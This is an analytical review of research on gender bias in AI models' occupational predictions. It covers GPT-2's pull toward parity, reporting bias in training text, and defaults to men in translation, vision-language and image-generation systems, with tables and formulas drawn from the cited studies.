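| Sentences counted under the wrong job | 16–24% if 47% of them are about women, fewer if they mostly involve the rarer gender | Unknown |
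| High temperature | 1.3–1.5 | Impossible, as it was 1 |

The direction of the GPT-2 result is therefore probably real, but its size is probably somewhat inflated. Floors, ceilings and poor matches could together account for several percentage points. Miscounted job titles are the most serious remaining doubt, because a handful of sentences can greatly change the measured share for a heavily skewed occupation. Nurses and mechanics have close BLS categories, so a poor match explains little of their results. However, the study does not report their predicted shares or how many sentences were used to calculate them.

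Kirk and colleagues have released their materials and data, so the easiest check would be to read the sentences about women mechanics and men nurses, if the release includes them. Another check is to sort occupations into groups by one year's BLS figures and measure the gaps against another year's, using only close matches. An occupation that landed in a group because of sampling error in the first year would be less likely to have the same error in the second.

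A researcher could also give GPT-2 the job and read the probabilities of "she" and "he" directly, which needs no job-title program and no sampling. *Causally Testing Gender Bias in LLMs* (2022) recommends predicting the demographic group instead of the stereotype because this reduces noise. Probabilities also seem steadier than counted answers. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) reworded prompts about physical attributes, and the counted pronouns changed more than the probabilities did. If the pull toward parity still appeared with this method, miscounted titles could not be the cause.

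The most complete test uses made-up data with known answers. Che and colleagues built an artificial model with 19 known shares of women between 5% and 95%, then drew 2,000 samples at each share. The sampling methods that should reproduce the shares gave slopes between 0.98 and 1.01, while LLaDA's default method gave 3.34 when it filled one blank at a time. A similar test for GPT-2 could use sentences written with known shares of women in each job and run them through the original job-title program and category matching. Any gap between the known and measured shares would come from the method.

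## What training text says about men and women at work

If GPT-2's pull toward parity is real, the model may have learned it from its training text. Kirk and colleagues suggest this in their conclusion as one possible reason, but they did not test it. People expect nurses and secretaries to be women, so newspapers and social media may give extra coverage to men in these jobs, and to women who are plumbers or software developers. A model that copied such text would overrepresent both groups. Software developers are a poor example, because GPT-2 seemed to exaggerate the skew among software engineers.

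### Reporting bias

This would be a case of reporting bias. People tend to mention what is unusual and leave out what their readers will assume, so text overrepresents unusual things and underrepresents ordinary ones. Ju and colleagues cite an experiment in which speakers almost always called a lone blue banana "the blue banana" but never called a lone yellow one "the yellow banana". Anyone who counted the colours in these descriptions would conclude that bananas are blue. *The Minority Dilemma in Communication* (2025) describes a similar habit in news reports, which often mention that someone belongs to a minority group but leave majority membership unstated.

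A writer might label a worker's gender ("male nurse"), or a newspaper might run a feature on the one man on a ward and none on his colleagues. Either way, if writers reveal gender twice as often for the exceptions as for typical workers, the odds move toward an even split by a factor of two. Among workers whose gender the text reveals, the share of women then falls from 88% to 79% for nurses and rises from 3% to 6% for mechanics. A fairly modest bias would match GPT-2's average errors. Lowering a share of 88% by 6.5 points takes a factor of about 1.7, and raising a share of 10% by 8.7 points takes a factor of about 2.1.

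But gender differs from the colour of a banana, because writers in English routinely reveal it through pronouns. Few people would call a typical nurse a "female nurse", but they would soon write "she". These pronouns dilute the effect of explicit gender labels, so that effect depends on how common the labels are.

### Male nurses and female carpenters

Ju and colleagues counted labels in about 119 billion words of Reddit discussions, written up to July 2019, and 3 billion words of English Wikipedia from April 2023. They took 37 job titles and used a grammar-parsing program to find each place where a word such as "male" or "female" directly described the title. They then compared the frequency of labels with how skewed each job was, which they measured as:

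genderedness = 1 − H, where H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the observed share of women and H is the entropy, a measure of how uncertain a worker's gender is. An evenly split job scores 0 and a job with only one gender scores 1. Nursing, at 88% women, scores about 0.47.

Ju and colleagues reasoned that if people use gender labels, as in "female carpenter", to mark the unusual, the labels should be more common for jobs with a larger gender skew. They found almost no relationship between skew and labeling, with correlations of 0.13 on Reddit and −0.12 in Wikipedia. On Reddit, both "male" and "female" labels were more common for jobs with more women (a correlation of about 0.5). The corresponding correlations in Wikipedia were 0.20 at most. Ju and colleagues conclude that female carpenters are not like blue bananas, whose color people mention because it is unusual, and that people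 may think about gender more when a job is associated with women.

This is weaker evidence against the exceptional-cases explanation than it seems, because a very skewed job has few exceptions to label. Suppose writers label 1% of typical workers and 10% of exceptions. They would then label 3.7% of workers in a job with 30% exceptions, but only 1.45% in a job with 5% exceptions. Labels could therefore be rarer in the most skewed jobs even with a strong reporting bias. The correlation for "female" labels has a similar problem. It uses labels per mention of the job title, and a job with more women gives writers more chances to use the word.

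For a model's predicted shares, what matters more is which gender receives the labels. Ju and colleagues list these counts in their appendix.

| Job title | Observed share of women, 2023 | Women's share of labels, Reddit | Women's share of labels, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 88.1% | 32.7% | 57.9% |
| Secretary | 94.8% | 62.3% | 81.7% |
| Carpenter | 3.5% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Driver | 21.8% | 67.5% | 75.8% |

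Reddit users labelled nurses as male 24,441 times and as female 11,889 times. If the nurses they discussed had the same gender mix as nurses overall, users were about 15 times as likely to state a nurse's gender when the nurse was a man. On the same assumption, they were about 19 times as likely to state a carpenter's gender when the carpenter was a woman. "Driver" is a less reliable example, since it can mean anyone driving a car.

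The pattern extends beyond these four titles. By the 2023 figures, nine of the titles are male-dominated and eight are female-dominated. On Reddit, the labels for all 17 are less skewed than the workforce. In the male-dominated jobs, women average 16% of the workers but 45% of the labels. In the female-dominated jobs, they average 87% of the workers but 54% of the labels. In Wikipedia, the same is true of 15 of the 17 titles, and one of the two exceptions ("mover") has only 11 labels. So the labels have the pattern that Kirk and colleagues' explanation depends on, even though the study's main test points the other way.

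But gender labels are rare. On Reddit, only 1.5% of mentions of "nurse" and 0.3% of mentions of "carpenter" have one. Suppose that pronouns and names reveal the gender in another 20% of mentions, in the same proportions as the real workforce. Among mentions that reveal gender, adding the labels would lower the share of women from 88% to 84% for nurses, but raise it only from 3.5% to 4.0% for carpenters. On these assumptions, labels could account for a good part of the gap in nursing and almost none in carpentry.

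Some mentions of a worker's gender also have little to do with surprise. Ju and colleagues read 80 Reddit comments, 20 for each combination of "male" or "female" with "nurse" or "carpenter". Gender in the workplace was a topic in 80% of the comments about female carpenters and 30% of those about male ones, as reporting bias would suggest. For nurses, though, it came up slightly more often in comments about women (70%) than in those about men (60%). Much of the talk about nurses was offensive or sexual.

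Newspaper features about unusual workers could have a larger effect than labels, because every "he" in a profile of a male nurse adds to the count. Ju and colleagues did not measure this. Neither of their collections is GPT-2's training text, which OpenAI gathered from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and did not release. Kirk and colleagues' explanation therefore remains unsettled. The evidence from labels supports the direction of the effect they propose but is probably too weak to account for its size.

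Ju and colleagues also tested how a model uses labels by giving Meta's Llama 2 the title and first 256 words of each Wikipedia article and having it write the rest. Women's share of the labels rose for 26 of the 37 titles, including from 76% to 91% for drivers and from 82% to 90% for secretaries. The model seems to have learned to label women, since a model that had learned to label exceptions more strongly should have labelled more male secretaries.

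### Too few women in most jobs

In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) counted pronouns and family words as well as labels in Dolma, a collection of about three trillion tokens that the Allen Institute for AI published with its first OLMo models. They sampled 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations and looked for sentences that contained both the job title and a gendered word, such as "he", "she", "husband" or "wife".

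Only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words. The most female was "homemaker", at 84.8%. That count is a little hard to interpret on its own because the list includes many jobs held mostly by men, such as blacksmith, boxer and plumber. Thaler and colleagues' comparison with BLS data is more informative, and shows that Dolma under-represents women in most occupations. Kirk and colleagues cite a similar imbalance in OntoNotes, a dataset that includes news and web text, where mentions of men were more than twice as likely as mentions of women to contain a job title.

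A model that copied text that mentions too few women should predict too few women among taxi drivers as well as among nurses. The base version of OLMo, trained on Dolma, did under-predict women in most occupations. But GPT-2 predicted too many women in male-dominated jobs, which a general shortage of women in the text cannot explain.

The shortage may not even explain why GPT-2 predicted too few women in female-dominated jobs, because Kirk and colleagues put equal numbers of women and men in their prompts. If writers mention only half of the women in every job, nurses are still the same fraction of the women mentioned, so the predicted share, which Kirk and colleagues calculate from that fraction, would not change. A prompt that starts with the job would show the full shortage. The same training text could therefore produce a shift toward men in one study and no shift in another, even if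 the model had learned the same thing.

Dolma may also compress the gender skew of occupations somewhat. Thaler and colleagues report each sector's average distance from an even split between female and male words. In construction and extraction, the distance was 37 percentage points, so female words averaged at least 13%, although only 3.5% of carpenters are women. In administrative support, which includes secretaries, receptionists and librarians, the distance was 10 points, so female words averaged at most 60%.

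These figures probably overstate the compression. A gendered word in the same sentence as a job title may refer to someone else, so "She called the plumber" links a woman with plumbing. These mistakes move every occupation toward the overall mix of gendered words, much as misread gender moves shares toward 50%. Dolma is public, so researchers could get a better estimate by running a program on it that works out which person each pronoun refers to.

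### How a model picks up the association

Word counts in a corpus predict a model's output only if the model learns them faithfully. In *The Birth of Bias*, van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022) tracked this learning in a small LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time. They trained it on about 90 million words of English Wikipedia from three random starting points and saved copies of the model during training.

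The model stores each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers looked for the direction that best separated the embeddings of 18 clearly gendered words into female and male, then measured how far 54 job titles lay along it. Early in training, a title's position depended mostly on how common the word was. The correlation between the titles' positions and US labour statistics then grew to about 0.4 by the end of the third pass through the text and stayed there for the remaining 37. "Nurse", which occurs 783 times in the text, became associated with women earlier than "receptionist", which occurs 66 times, though both associations ended up strong.

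Gender associations in Wikipedia's text matched the labour market fairly poorly. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how strongly each job title was associated with gendered words up to 35 words away. The difference between a title's male and female associations had a correlation of only 0.33 with the labour statistics. The correlation was 0.23 for female words alone and 0.12 for male words alone. The model's correlation of 0.4 suggests that it also used information not captured by these counts.

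The model learned the two genders in different ways. A single number in each embedding came to hold most of the information about gender, and it mainly separated female words from everything else. Information about male words was spread across the other numbers. Van der Wal and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that language models default to male and predict a feminine word only after explicit evidence for it. When there is little evidence, this default would again skew predictions toward men.

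Compression could also occur if a model falls back on its average for all jobs when a job title is rare in its training text. Rare titles should then have the least skewed predictions, but GPT-2 appeared to exaggerate the skew for some of its less frequent titles, such as massage therapist. *The Birth of Bias* can't show whether this fallback happens, because it measured the strength of associations, not predicted shares. A correlation of 0.4 is compatible with a slope above or below 1.

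### Compression in people's own estimates

People who estimate the gender split of occupations make an error very similar to GPT-2's. In *True gender ratios and stereotype rating norms*, Garnham, Doehren and Gygax (2015) used ratings of 422 roles from an earlier survey of 281 English-speaking respondents. Respondents estimated the real proportions of women and men in steps of 10 percentage points, and were told to set aside their views on equality. Garnham and colleagues looked up the true proportions, mostly in UK government statistics, and found good matches for 205 roles.

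The ratings had a correlation of 0.85 with the true shares. Across all 290 roles with any match, the ratings averaged 43% women, compared with 44% in the statistics. But the ratings ranged only from 15% to 84%, while the true shares ranged from 0% to 100%.

Gygax, Garnham and Doehren (2016), in *What Do True Gender Ratios and Stereotype Norms Really Tell Us?*, fitted a line to the same data and found a slope of 0.48. Some of the true shares of exactly 0% or 100% were suspect, because the statistics office does not publish very small counts. Without these cases, 154 roles remained and the line became:

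estimated share = 21.4% + 0.564 × true share

People would estimate that a job with 88% women has about 71%, and that a job with 10% women has about 27%. Both estimates are 17 points too close to 50%, an error two to three times as large as GPT-2's average errors.

Part of this may come from the survey. Garnham and colleagues point out that respondents may have avoided the ends of the scale because they knew of exceptions or wanted to seem open-minded. Gygax and colleagues doubt that the scale explains everything. Their line predicts that respondents would rate a job with no women as 21% women, about two steps from the end of the scale. Errors in matching roles to official categories would also flatten the line.

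The same pattern appears in estimates that have nothing to do with jobs. *Bias and ignorance in demographic perception* (Landy, Guay and Marghetis, 2017) analysed surveys from 14 countries and found that people overestimate the size of small groups and underestimate that of large ones, whatever the group. In one poll, Americans estimated that over 20% of people were LGBT, when the real figure was about 3%. A 2025 YouGov survey of 3,906 Americans also found that people greatly overestimated the size of small groups.

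Landy and colleagues explain this as a reasonable response to uncertainty. Someone with little information about a group does well to mix it with a general expectation about how large groups tend to be. They also argue that people think about proportions in terms of odds. A simple version of the model is:

log-odds of estimate = g × log-odds of true share + (1 − g) × log-odds of expected share

The weight g is lower when people are less certain. If g is 0.5 and the expected share is 50%, a true share of 88% becomes 73% and a true share of 10% becomes 25%. Both results are close to the ratings of occupations.

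Kardosh and Sklar (2026), in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, argue that rare groups also attract attention and are easier to remember. In their experiments, participants saw sets of faces of which 45% were Black, and on average estimated the share at above 50%. Mixing the true share with an expectation of 50% or less could not give an estimate above 50%. The experiments were about race, but if the same is true of jobs, a male nurse may be easier to remember as well as more tempting to write about.

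Writers could pass this compression on to a model, mainly through fiction, made-up examples and general claims about who does a job. Their beliefs make little difference when they describe real people, because a reporter who thinks that 71% of nurses are women will still write "she" about a nurse who is a woman. If the gender mix in such fiction, examples and claims matched people's estimates and all other text matched the labour statistics, such text would have to contain about 38% of the mentions to lower a share of 88% by 6.5 points, and about 51% to raise a share of 10% by 8.7 points. Both proportions seem high for ordinary web pages.

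The gender split among fictional workers may not match people's estimates. A novelist who needs one nurse may well choose a woman every time, rather than 71% of the time. Gygax and colleagues describe experiments in which readers had trouble with a sentence about "men" after one that mentioned nurses, but not after one that mentioned musicians. People who give moderate percentages in a survey can still picture the typical gender when they read, and if they write the same way, their stories would exaggerate the skew. No published study appears to have traced writers' compressed beliefs through their text to a model's predicted shares.

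## Translation and image tasks in which models default to men

GPT-2 predicted too few women among nurses and secretaries, but a model can do this without shifting its predictions toward parity, by defaulting to men whenever the input doesn't reveal a worker's gender. This default is an extreme form of a general shift toward men, so it also lowers the predicted share of women in male-dominated jobs.

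Several recent studies found that models default to men in translation and image tasks. In all of these studies the model had to supply the worker's gender, which GPT-2 did not have to do in the study by Kirk and colleagues.

### Workers whose gender is hidden

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in text. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) tested four of these models on pictures of people at work whose gender is not visible. They generated the pictures with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, using faceless or obscured figures in settings that suggest an occupation. A human annotator removed any that showed signs of gender. The results cover 60 pictures for each of 15 occupations. The four models (Qwen2-VL, Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA and InternVL2.5) are small, openly available and fairly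 old.

When the researchers asked for a description of what the person was doing, three of the models almost never mentioned gender. The researchers then asked for a one-word answer to "If you had to guess, is this person male or female?" In the BLS data, 92% of hairdressers are women, but the models answered "male" for 88–97% of the hairdresser pictures.

| Occupation | Observed share of women, 2025 | "Female" answers, range across the four models |
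|---|---|---|
| Construction worker | 4.7% | 0% |
| Pilot | 7.0% | 12–42% |
| Scientist | 49.4% | 2–12% |
| Nurse | 87.3% | 42–67% |
| Hairdresser | 92.0% | 3–12% |
| Babysitter | 93.2% | 3–28% |
| Preschool teacher | 97.1% | 27–60% |
| Makeup artist | 98.0% | 60–88% |

The models' answers skew toward men compared with the BLS data. Seven of the 15 occupations are more than 75% women. They average 91% women in the BLS data but only 23–42% in the models' answers. All four models answered "male" for every construction worker, firefighter, delivery driver and chef. Scientists, who are close to parity, were at most 12% female in the models' answers.

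Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe the default as always male and never female. They mean that no mostly male occupation came out mostly female. All four models did err in the other direction for pilots, showing a higher share of women than the BLS data. For LLaVA and InternVL2.5 the difference is about three pictures out of 60, which could be chance, but the two Qwen models showed 37% and 42% women.

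Pilots also show how easily an average over a few occupations can mislead. With the GPT-2 study's 25% cut-off, the male-dominated jobs here are construction worker, firefighter, delivery driver and pilot. They average 6% women in the BLS data and about 10% in the two Qwen models' answers. The whole excess comes from pilots, but the averages for male- and female-dominated jobs alone would suggest that these models pull toward parity. Marin-Llobet and colleagues use a 30% cut-off, which adds chefs and puts the Qwen averages below the BLS average.

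Some of the "male" answers may come from cues in the pictures, because a figure without a face still has a build and clothes. The models respond to the setting and the clothing. Changing a nurse's scrubs from blue to pink more than doubled the strength of Qwen2-VL's internal association with women. Real photographs of construction workers and nurses gave similar results, but there were few of them and none showed hairdressers.

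The researchers also measured whether the representation of the picture at each layer of the models (each successive step of processing) was closer to words for women or words for men. For hairdressers, florists and preschool teachers, it leaned female midway through, but that lean faded or reversed before the answer. The base version of Qwen2-VL already showed a milder form of this fading, so post-training did not create it. But when the researchers gave the model only the name of a job such as "nurse", with no picture, the association with women grew stronger toward the end. The image results therefore don't reliably predict what the same model would write about a nurse in a story.

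### From Basque into Spanish and French

Basque has no grammatical gender, and its pronouns are neutral, but a translator working into French has to choose between "infirmier" and "infirmière" for a nurse. Spanish requires the same kind of choice. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez, 2026) tested how 15 systems, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google Translate, translate 1,827 Basque sentences that mention occupations. All but one of the systems translated into both languages. The study compared the gender of each translated job title with figures from Lanbide, the Basque public employment service.

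Their main measure comes from Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues (2025), in *Assumed Identities*, and is called GRAPE. For masculine forms it is:

GRAPE-M = (masculine share of translations − men's share of workers) / men's share of workers

A score of 0 means that the share of masculine translations equals the share of men in the job, and a score of 1 means that it is twice as large. Only 3.5% of housekeepers in the Basque Country are men, and the average score for housekeepers was 23.4 in Spanish and 24.6 in French. These scores imply that about 85% of the Spanish translations and 90% of the French ones were masculine. The percentages are approximate, because the published score for cashiers would imply that 104% of their Spanish translations were masculine.

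Housekeepers have the highest score of any occupation that Murillo and colleagues list, partly because the formula divides by the share of men in the occupation, which is very small for housekeepers. Hairdressers, who are 86.2% women, score only 5.9, but that corresponds to about 95% masculine translations, a higher percentage than for housekeepers.

Nurse was the only occupation for which several systems used mostly feminine forms. In Spanish, these forms were 18% more common than women's share of the job would predict, and in French they were 16% more common. These differences are relative, so the excess is modest. GPT-2 had the opposite result for nurses.

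The systems show little sign of pushing male-dominated jobs toward parity. In a job with 5% women, a system would double the share of women by using the feminine in 10% of its translations. Murillo and colleagues found only ten cases in which feminine forms were more than twice as common as women in the job, and most of those were mistakes or ambiguous words. One system, for example, translated "ertzain", a Basque police officer, as "la Ertzaintza", the name of the police force. This count would miss smaller increases in jobs with, say, 20% women, but every system favoured masculine forms overall.

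The translations also followed the labour market only loosely. In Spanish, the correlation between an occupation's share of feminine translations and its observed share of women ranged from 0.07 for a small Llama model to 0.49 for GPT-5. In French, it ranged from 0.16 to 0.43. Even a correlation of 0.49 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation. A default to men doesn't always weaken the correlation, which would still be 1 if a system subtracted 20 points from every occupation's share of women. But when a model translates many occupations almost entirely in the masculine, most of the differences between them disappear.

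### Masculine grammar and forced choices

A translation system can use a masculine job title without predicting that the worker is a man. Spanish and French use the masculine for people whose gender is unknown, so a system that writes "the secretary" in the masculine may be following that convention. Icelandic is an extreme case. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) cites a count in which 381 of 394 Icelandic occupation terms were masculine. Masculine agreement is correct with these terms whatever the person's gender, so counting masculine forms in Icelandic would show almost nothing about the gender a model assumes.

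Models can follow the masculine convention even when the sentence identifies the worker as a woman. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) tested three related models on translation from English into Italian. When the English used "they", Llama 2 and a version with further training on translation data chose the masculine about 85% of the time, and an instruction-tuned version did so 75% of the time. The first two never used the feminine form for "mechanic". When the English referred to the worker as "she", Llama 2 produced a correct feminine job title in only 23% of sentences, compared with 81% correct masculine titles for "he". The pronoun gave the worker's gender in those sentences, so the errors can't be read as estimates of the workforce's gender balance.

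Grammar doesn't fully explain the imbalance. English job titles rarely have a gender, but Farkas and Németh (2020), in *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, found a similar imbalance when Google Translate turned Hungarian sentences with neutral pronouns into English. The errors went against both genders, but far more often against women. The English tradition of using "he" for anyone may have contributed. But the models also chose "male" for hairdressers when the question about the hidden workers offered "male" and "female" as plain alternatives.

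When a model must choose one gender, a moderate lean toward men can become a nearly complete default. Suppose a model divides the odds of a woman by ten in every job. In a job with 88% women, the odds fall from 7.3:1 to 0.73:1, or 42%. If the model always outputs the likelier gender, it will never output "female" for that job, whereas sampling in proportion to its probabilities would produce "female" 42% of the time.

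Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues had six systems translate 9,805 English texts, which covered 436 occupations, into French and Greek. On average, a system translated 293 of those occupations with the same gender every time, usually the masculine, although the texts ranged from news reports to conversations.

However, a system forced to choose a gender would make female-dominated jobs entirely female if it didn't lean toward men. In France, more than 90% of administrative and specialised secretaries were women in 2023, but most of the systems made them masculine over 80% of the time. The same study grouped occupations by stereotype ratings from 1975. Jobs that people saw as neutral came out 84% to more than 99% masculine, depending on the system and language, about the same as jobs seen as male. Stereotypically female jobs came out 39–73% masculine. The systems seem to default to the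 masculine unless a job is strongly associated with women.

LLaVA's answers about hairdressers show how much forcing a model to choose a gender can change the result. When the researchers asked only for a description, LLaVA mentioned a woman in 27% of its answers and a man in 8%, so women made up about 77% of the answers that mentioned gender. When it had to choose, the share was 3%. The 77% comes from only about 21 answers, but chance can't plausibly explain such a large difference.

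### Image generators

Image generators also default to men, but they aren't language models, so they can't show whether a chatbot over-corrects. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) compared four versions of Stable Diffusion, using 100 pictures per occupation from each. They used a program to classify the apparent gender of the people pictured and compared the results with BLS data for 2023.

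Social workers were 82% women in the BLS data but only 22% in the pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1. Nurses were 87% women in the data and 58–65% in the pictures, depending on the version. The share of men was highest in pictures from the third version, SDXL, and lowest in those from the newest, so the versions did not improve steadily.

The pictures also showed too few women in jobs held mostly by men. Women were 16% of engineers in the BLS data but 3–4% in the pictures, and 22% of computer programmers but at most 3% in the pictures. Across the ten occupations that Gupta and Brown count as historically male, women averaged 20% of the workforce, and the published gaps imply that they made up 3–7% of the pictures. That group is broader than the male-dominated jobs of the GPT-2 study because it includes judges and scientists. Mechanics and pilots were exceptions in some versions, but two occupations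 out of 20 are too few to show a pull toward parity. The three older versions drew 12–20% of pilots as women, compared with 9% in the BLS data, while the newest drew 2%.

Midjourney, another image generator, also defaults to men. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) reports that when the prompt named the job, Midjourney drew women for only 11 of 67 occupations, including nurses and hairdressers. When the prompt described the work without naming the job, the image changed from a man to a woman for 13 occupations and from a woman to a man for two.

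Not every image generator defaults to men. *The Digital Mirror* (Leppälampi, Hyrynsalmi and Vanhala, 2025) compared two generators in spring 2024, grouping occupations by the share of women in Finnish statistics. DALL·E 3 drew women in 46.8% of pictures for jobs with more than 90% women, 3.2% for jobs with 40–60% and 1.8% for jobs with less than 10%. Ideogram's figures were 98.3%, 48.4% and 7.6%, each within the group's range in the real workforce. Four pictures per occupation from each generator are too few to establish whether Ideogram got individual jobs right, but it clearly had no general default to men.

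## How the wording of the task changes the result

A model may default to men in one task but not in another. Döll, Döhring and Müller (2024), in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, asked four models about the same 45 occupations in four ways. Depending on the task, GPT-4 predicted too few women in both heavily male and heavily female occupations, too many in both, or shares closer to parity than the real ones.

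The other models were GPT-4o, also from OpenAI, and Google's PaLM 2 Text Bison and Gemini 1.0 Pro. All four are now several generations old, so their exact numbers are mostly of historical interest, but the task affects newer models' results too.

### Four ways to ask about the same job

Three of the tasks used 20 sentences that would suit any job, such as one about a cashier who received compliments for "her" or "his" friendly demeanor. The tasks were:

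- masked pronoun, in which the model fills in a pronoun that the researchers have blanked out;
- two sentences, in which the model sees a "her" version and a "his" version and picks the one more likely to occur in a typical scenario;
- completion, in which the model sees only the words before the pronoun and supplies the next one;
- names, in which the model lists ten possible first names for a person doing the job.

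For each job, Döll and colleagues ran every sentence five times and requested ten lists of names, which gave them 100 pronouns per task and 100 names. They told the models to choose a gendered pronoun, which ruled out "they". Then they fitted a line to the predicted and observed shares for each model and task. Each cell below gives the slope, then the intercept.

| Model | Masked pronoun | Two sentences | Completion | Ten names |
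|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.740, −16.6% | 0.428, 55.7% | 0.792, −14.3% | 0.420, 24.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.962, −10.1% | 0.329, 68.6% | 0.754, 2.7% | 0.351, 19.2% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.992, −9.9% | 0.490, 51.6% | 0.901, −1.9% | 0.588, 14.0% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.792, −11.1% | 0.325, 54.1% | 0.691, 0.2% | 0.518, 19.6% |

The results in the table look fairly similar across models but very different across tasks. Döll and colleagues also conclude that the task mattered more than the model.

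The lines are easier to compare as predicted shares. For GPT-4's name lists, an occupation with 90% women gets 24.5% + 0.42 × 90% = 62%, and one with 5% women gets 27%. The same calculation for all of GPT-4's tasks gives:

| GPT-4's task | Observed share 5% | Observed share 50% | Observed share 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked pronoun | below 0% | 20% | 50% |
| Two sentences | 58% | 77% | 94% |
| Completion | below 0% | 25% | 57% |
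| Ten names | 27% | 46% | 62% |

(A straight line can run below 0%. In practice this means almost no women.)

The results shifted toward parity only in the name lists. GPT-4 predicted too few women at all three points when it had to supply a pronoun, and too many when it had to choose between two complete sentences. Based on the line for the sentence choices, it would prefer the "her" version in 57% of the sentences about plumbers, who are 2.2% women. Döll and colleagues suggest that the results differ because a full sentence spells out the gender, but they did not test this.

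PaLM 2's completions came closest to the workforce, with about 3%, 43% and 79% women at the same three points, but the match is not quite as good as it seems. The researchers set the temperature almost to zero, so a model nearly always gave its most likely pronoun for a given sentence. The predicted share is therefore roughly the fraction of the 20 sentences in which "she" was more likely than "he", and it gives little information about how much more likely.

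Average errors can also mislead here. Döll and colleagues found that GPT-4's name lists had the smallest average error of its four tasks, whether compared with an even split or with the US workforce, even though the lists were compressed.

### Unisex names

Part of the pull toward an even split in the name lists comes from how the names were counted. Döll and colleagues classified a name as unisex unless at least 95% of the Americans who have it are the same gender, and counted each unisex name as half a woman and half a man. If unisex names make up the same fraction m of every list, this way of counting multiplies the slope by 1 − m.

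The study's text gives GPT-4's average share of unisex names as 23.1%, but this figure must be GPT-4o's, because GPT-4's share was no higher than 22% for any job (musicians). Leaving out the unisex names would raise GPT-4o's slope from 0.351 to about 0.46. This is approximate because the unisex share varied a lot between jobs, reaching 66% for designers. GPT-4's slope would rise from 0.42 to at most about 0.54.

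A harsher test counts the unisex names in whatever way most weakens the result. If 22% of GPT-4's names were unisex in every job, counting them all as women would raise the 62% to 73%, still well short of 90%. Counting them all as men would lower the 27% to 16%, still about three times the observed 5%. So GPT-4's lists do pull toward parity, although the published slope slightly overstates how much.

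Repetition in the sample is a bigger worry than the unisex names. At a temperature near zero, ten requests for the same list will probably produce nearly the same list each time, so the 100 names for a job may include only a few more than ten different names.

### Ten names in one reply

When a model writes ten names in one reply, its choice of each name can depend on the earlier ones. After three women's names, a man's name may become more likely, because people tend to vary the items when they write lists of examples. The prompt also asked for "possible" names, which suggests that the list should show a range. Döll and colleagues attribute the small errors in the name lists to requesting ten names at a time.

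The paper includes one list, for a cashier, which begins Emily, John, Sarah, Michael and keeps alternating between women's and men's names through the tenth. If each name were an independent draw with equal chances of being a woman's or a man's, about one list in 512 would alternate perfectly. One example is weak evidence, but the averages agree with it. GPT-4o's line implies about 51% women where the observed share is 90%. If ten names were drawn independently with a 90% chance of each being a woman's, only about one list in 600 would include five or more men.

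Separate requests can give a very different result from a list of names. *LLM Bias Evaluation* (2024) reports that at most 5% of the receptionists in GPT-4o's stories were men, whereas the model's line for name lists implies about half. Van der Linden and colleagues requested every profile separately and also found that models mostly gave an occupation a single gender. These are not clean comparisons, because stories and profiles differ from name lists in other ways.

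Another possible sign of balancing comes from *Simulating User Diversity in Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems using Large Language Models* (2025), in which OpenAI's o1 invented 45 men, 45 women and 10 people of diverse gender as users of a university chatbot. The equal numbers of men and women look deliberate, though 90 tosses of a fair coin would also split evenly about 8% of the time.

The best direct test of lists against single answers does not involve gender. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o 200 times to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with a probability of 30%. It answered A every time. The paper measured such errors by total variation distance, which for two options is the gap between the intended and actual shares. Across five tasks of this kind, the average distance was 0.52 when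 GPT-4o gave single answers and 0.03 when it wrote a list of example answers in one reply.

GPT-4o can write a 70–30 list when the prompt specifies one, so the list format does not force an even split. Döll and colleagues specified no shares, and the gender mix in the model's lists was much more even than in the workforce.

Single answers have the opposite problem, since they tend toward the most likely output. Raising the temperature doesn't really fix this. Jang and colleagues calculate that some of their tasks would need a temperature of about 17, and the maximum setting is 2. Varying the prompt helps more. When the researchers shuffled the answer options and reworded the questions in a simulated opinion survey, the average distance from the real results fell from 0.46 to 0.36. Varied wording may also be why the pronoun tasks gave shares between 0% and 100% even at a temperature near zero,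 since the most likely pronoun was not the same in all 20 sentences.

A researcher could easily test whether asking for a list changes how often a model gives women's names for an occupation. They could ask for one nurse's name in each of 100 separate conversations, then for ten lists of ten names, and compare the shares of women. No such test appears to have been published.

### Which worker is "she"?

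In *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023) gave models sentences containing a pronoun and asked which of two workers it referred to. A typical question was who was late in "the doctor phoned the nurse because she was late", where "she" could be either person. They wrote 15 such sentences, each with one stereotypically male and one stereotypically female job, and swapped the pronouns and the order of the jobs to make 60. Four models, all published in 2023, answered each question three times.

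The models pointed out the ambiguity only 5% of the time and otherwise mostly followed the stereotype. "She" made them 6.8 times as likely on average to choose the stereotypically female job, and "he" made them 3.4 times as likely to choose the stereotypically male one. Kotek and colleagues conclude that the models exaggerate the skew for women, choosing female jobs more often, and male jobs less often, than the labour statistics would suggest. The researchers found no parallel effect for men.

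Comparing a model's choices with labour statistics is flawed, because how often the model picks one worker depends on who else is in the sentence. If 80% of interior decorators and 3.5% of carpenters are women, and either worker is equally likely to be the one meant, the chance that "she" is the decorator is 80 / (80 + 3.5) = 96%. A model that used the true shares would therefore pick the decorator 96% of the time and seem to exaggerate the 80%. With a nurse (88% women) and a doctor (say 40%), the same model would pick the nurse only 69% of the time and seem to understate the 88%. Some of the reported exaggeration could therefore come from pairing jobs with very different shares of women.

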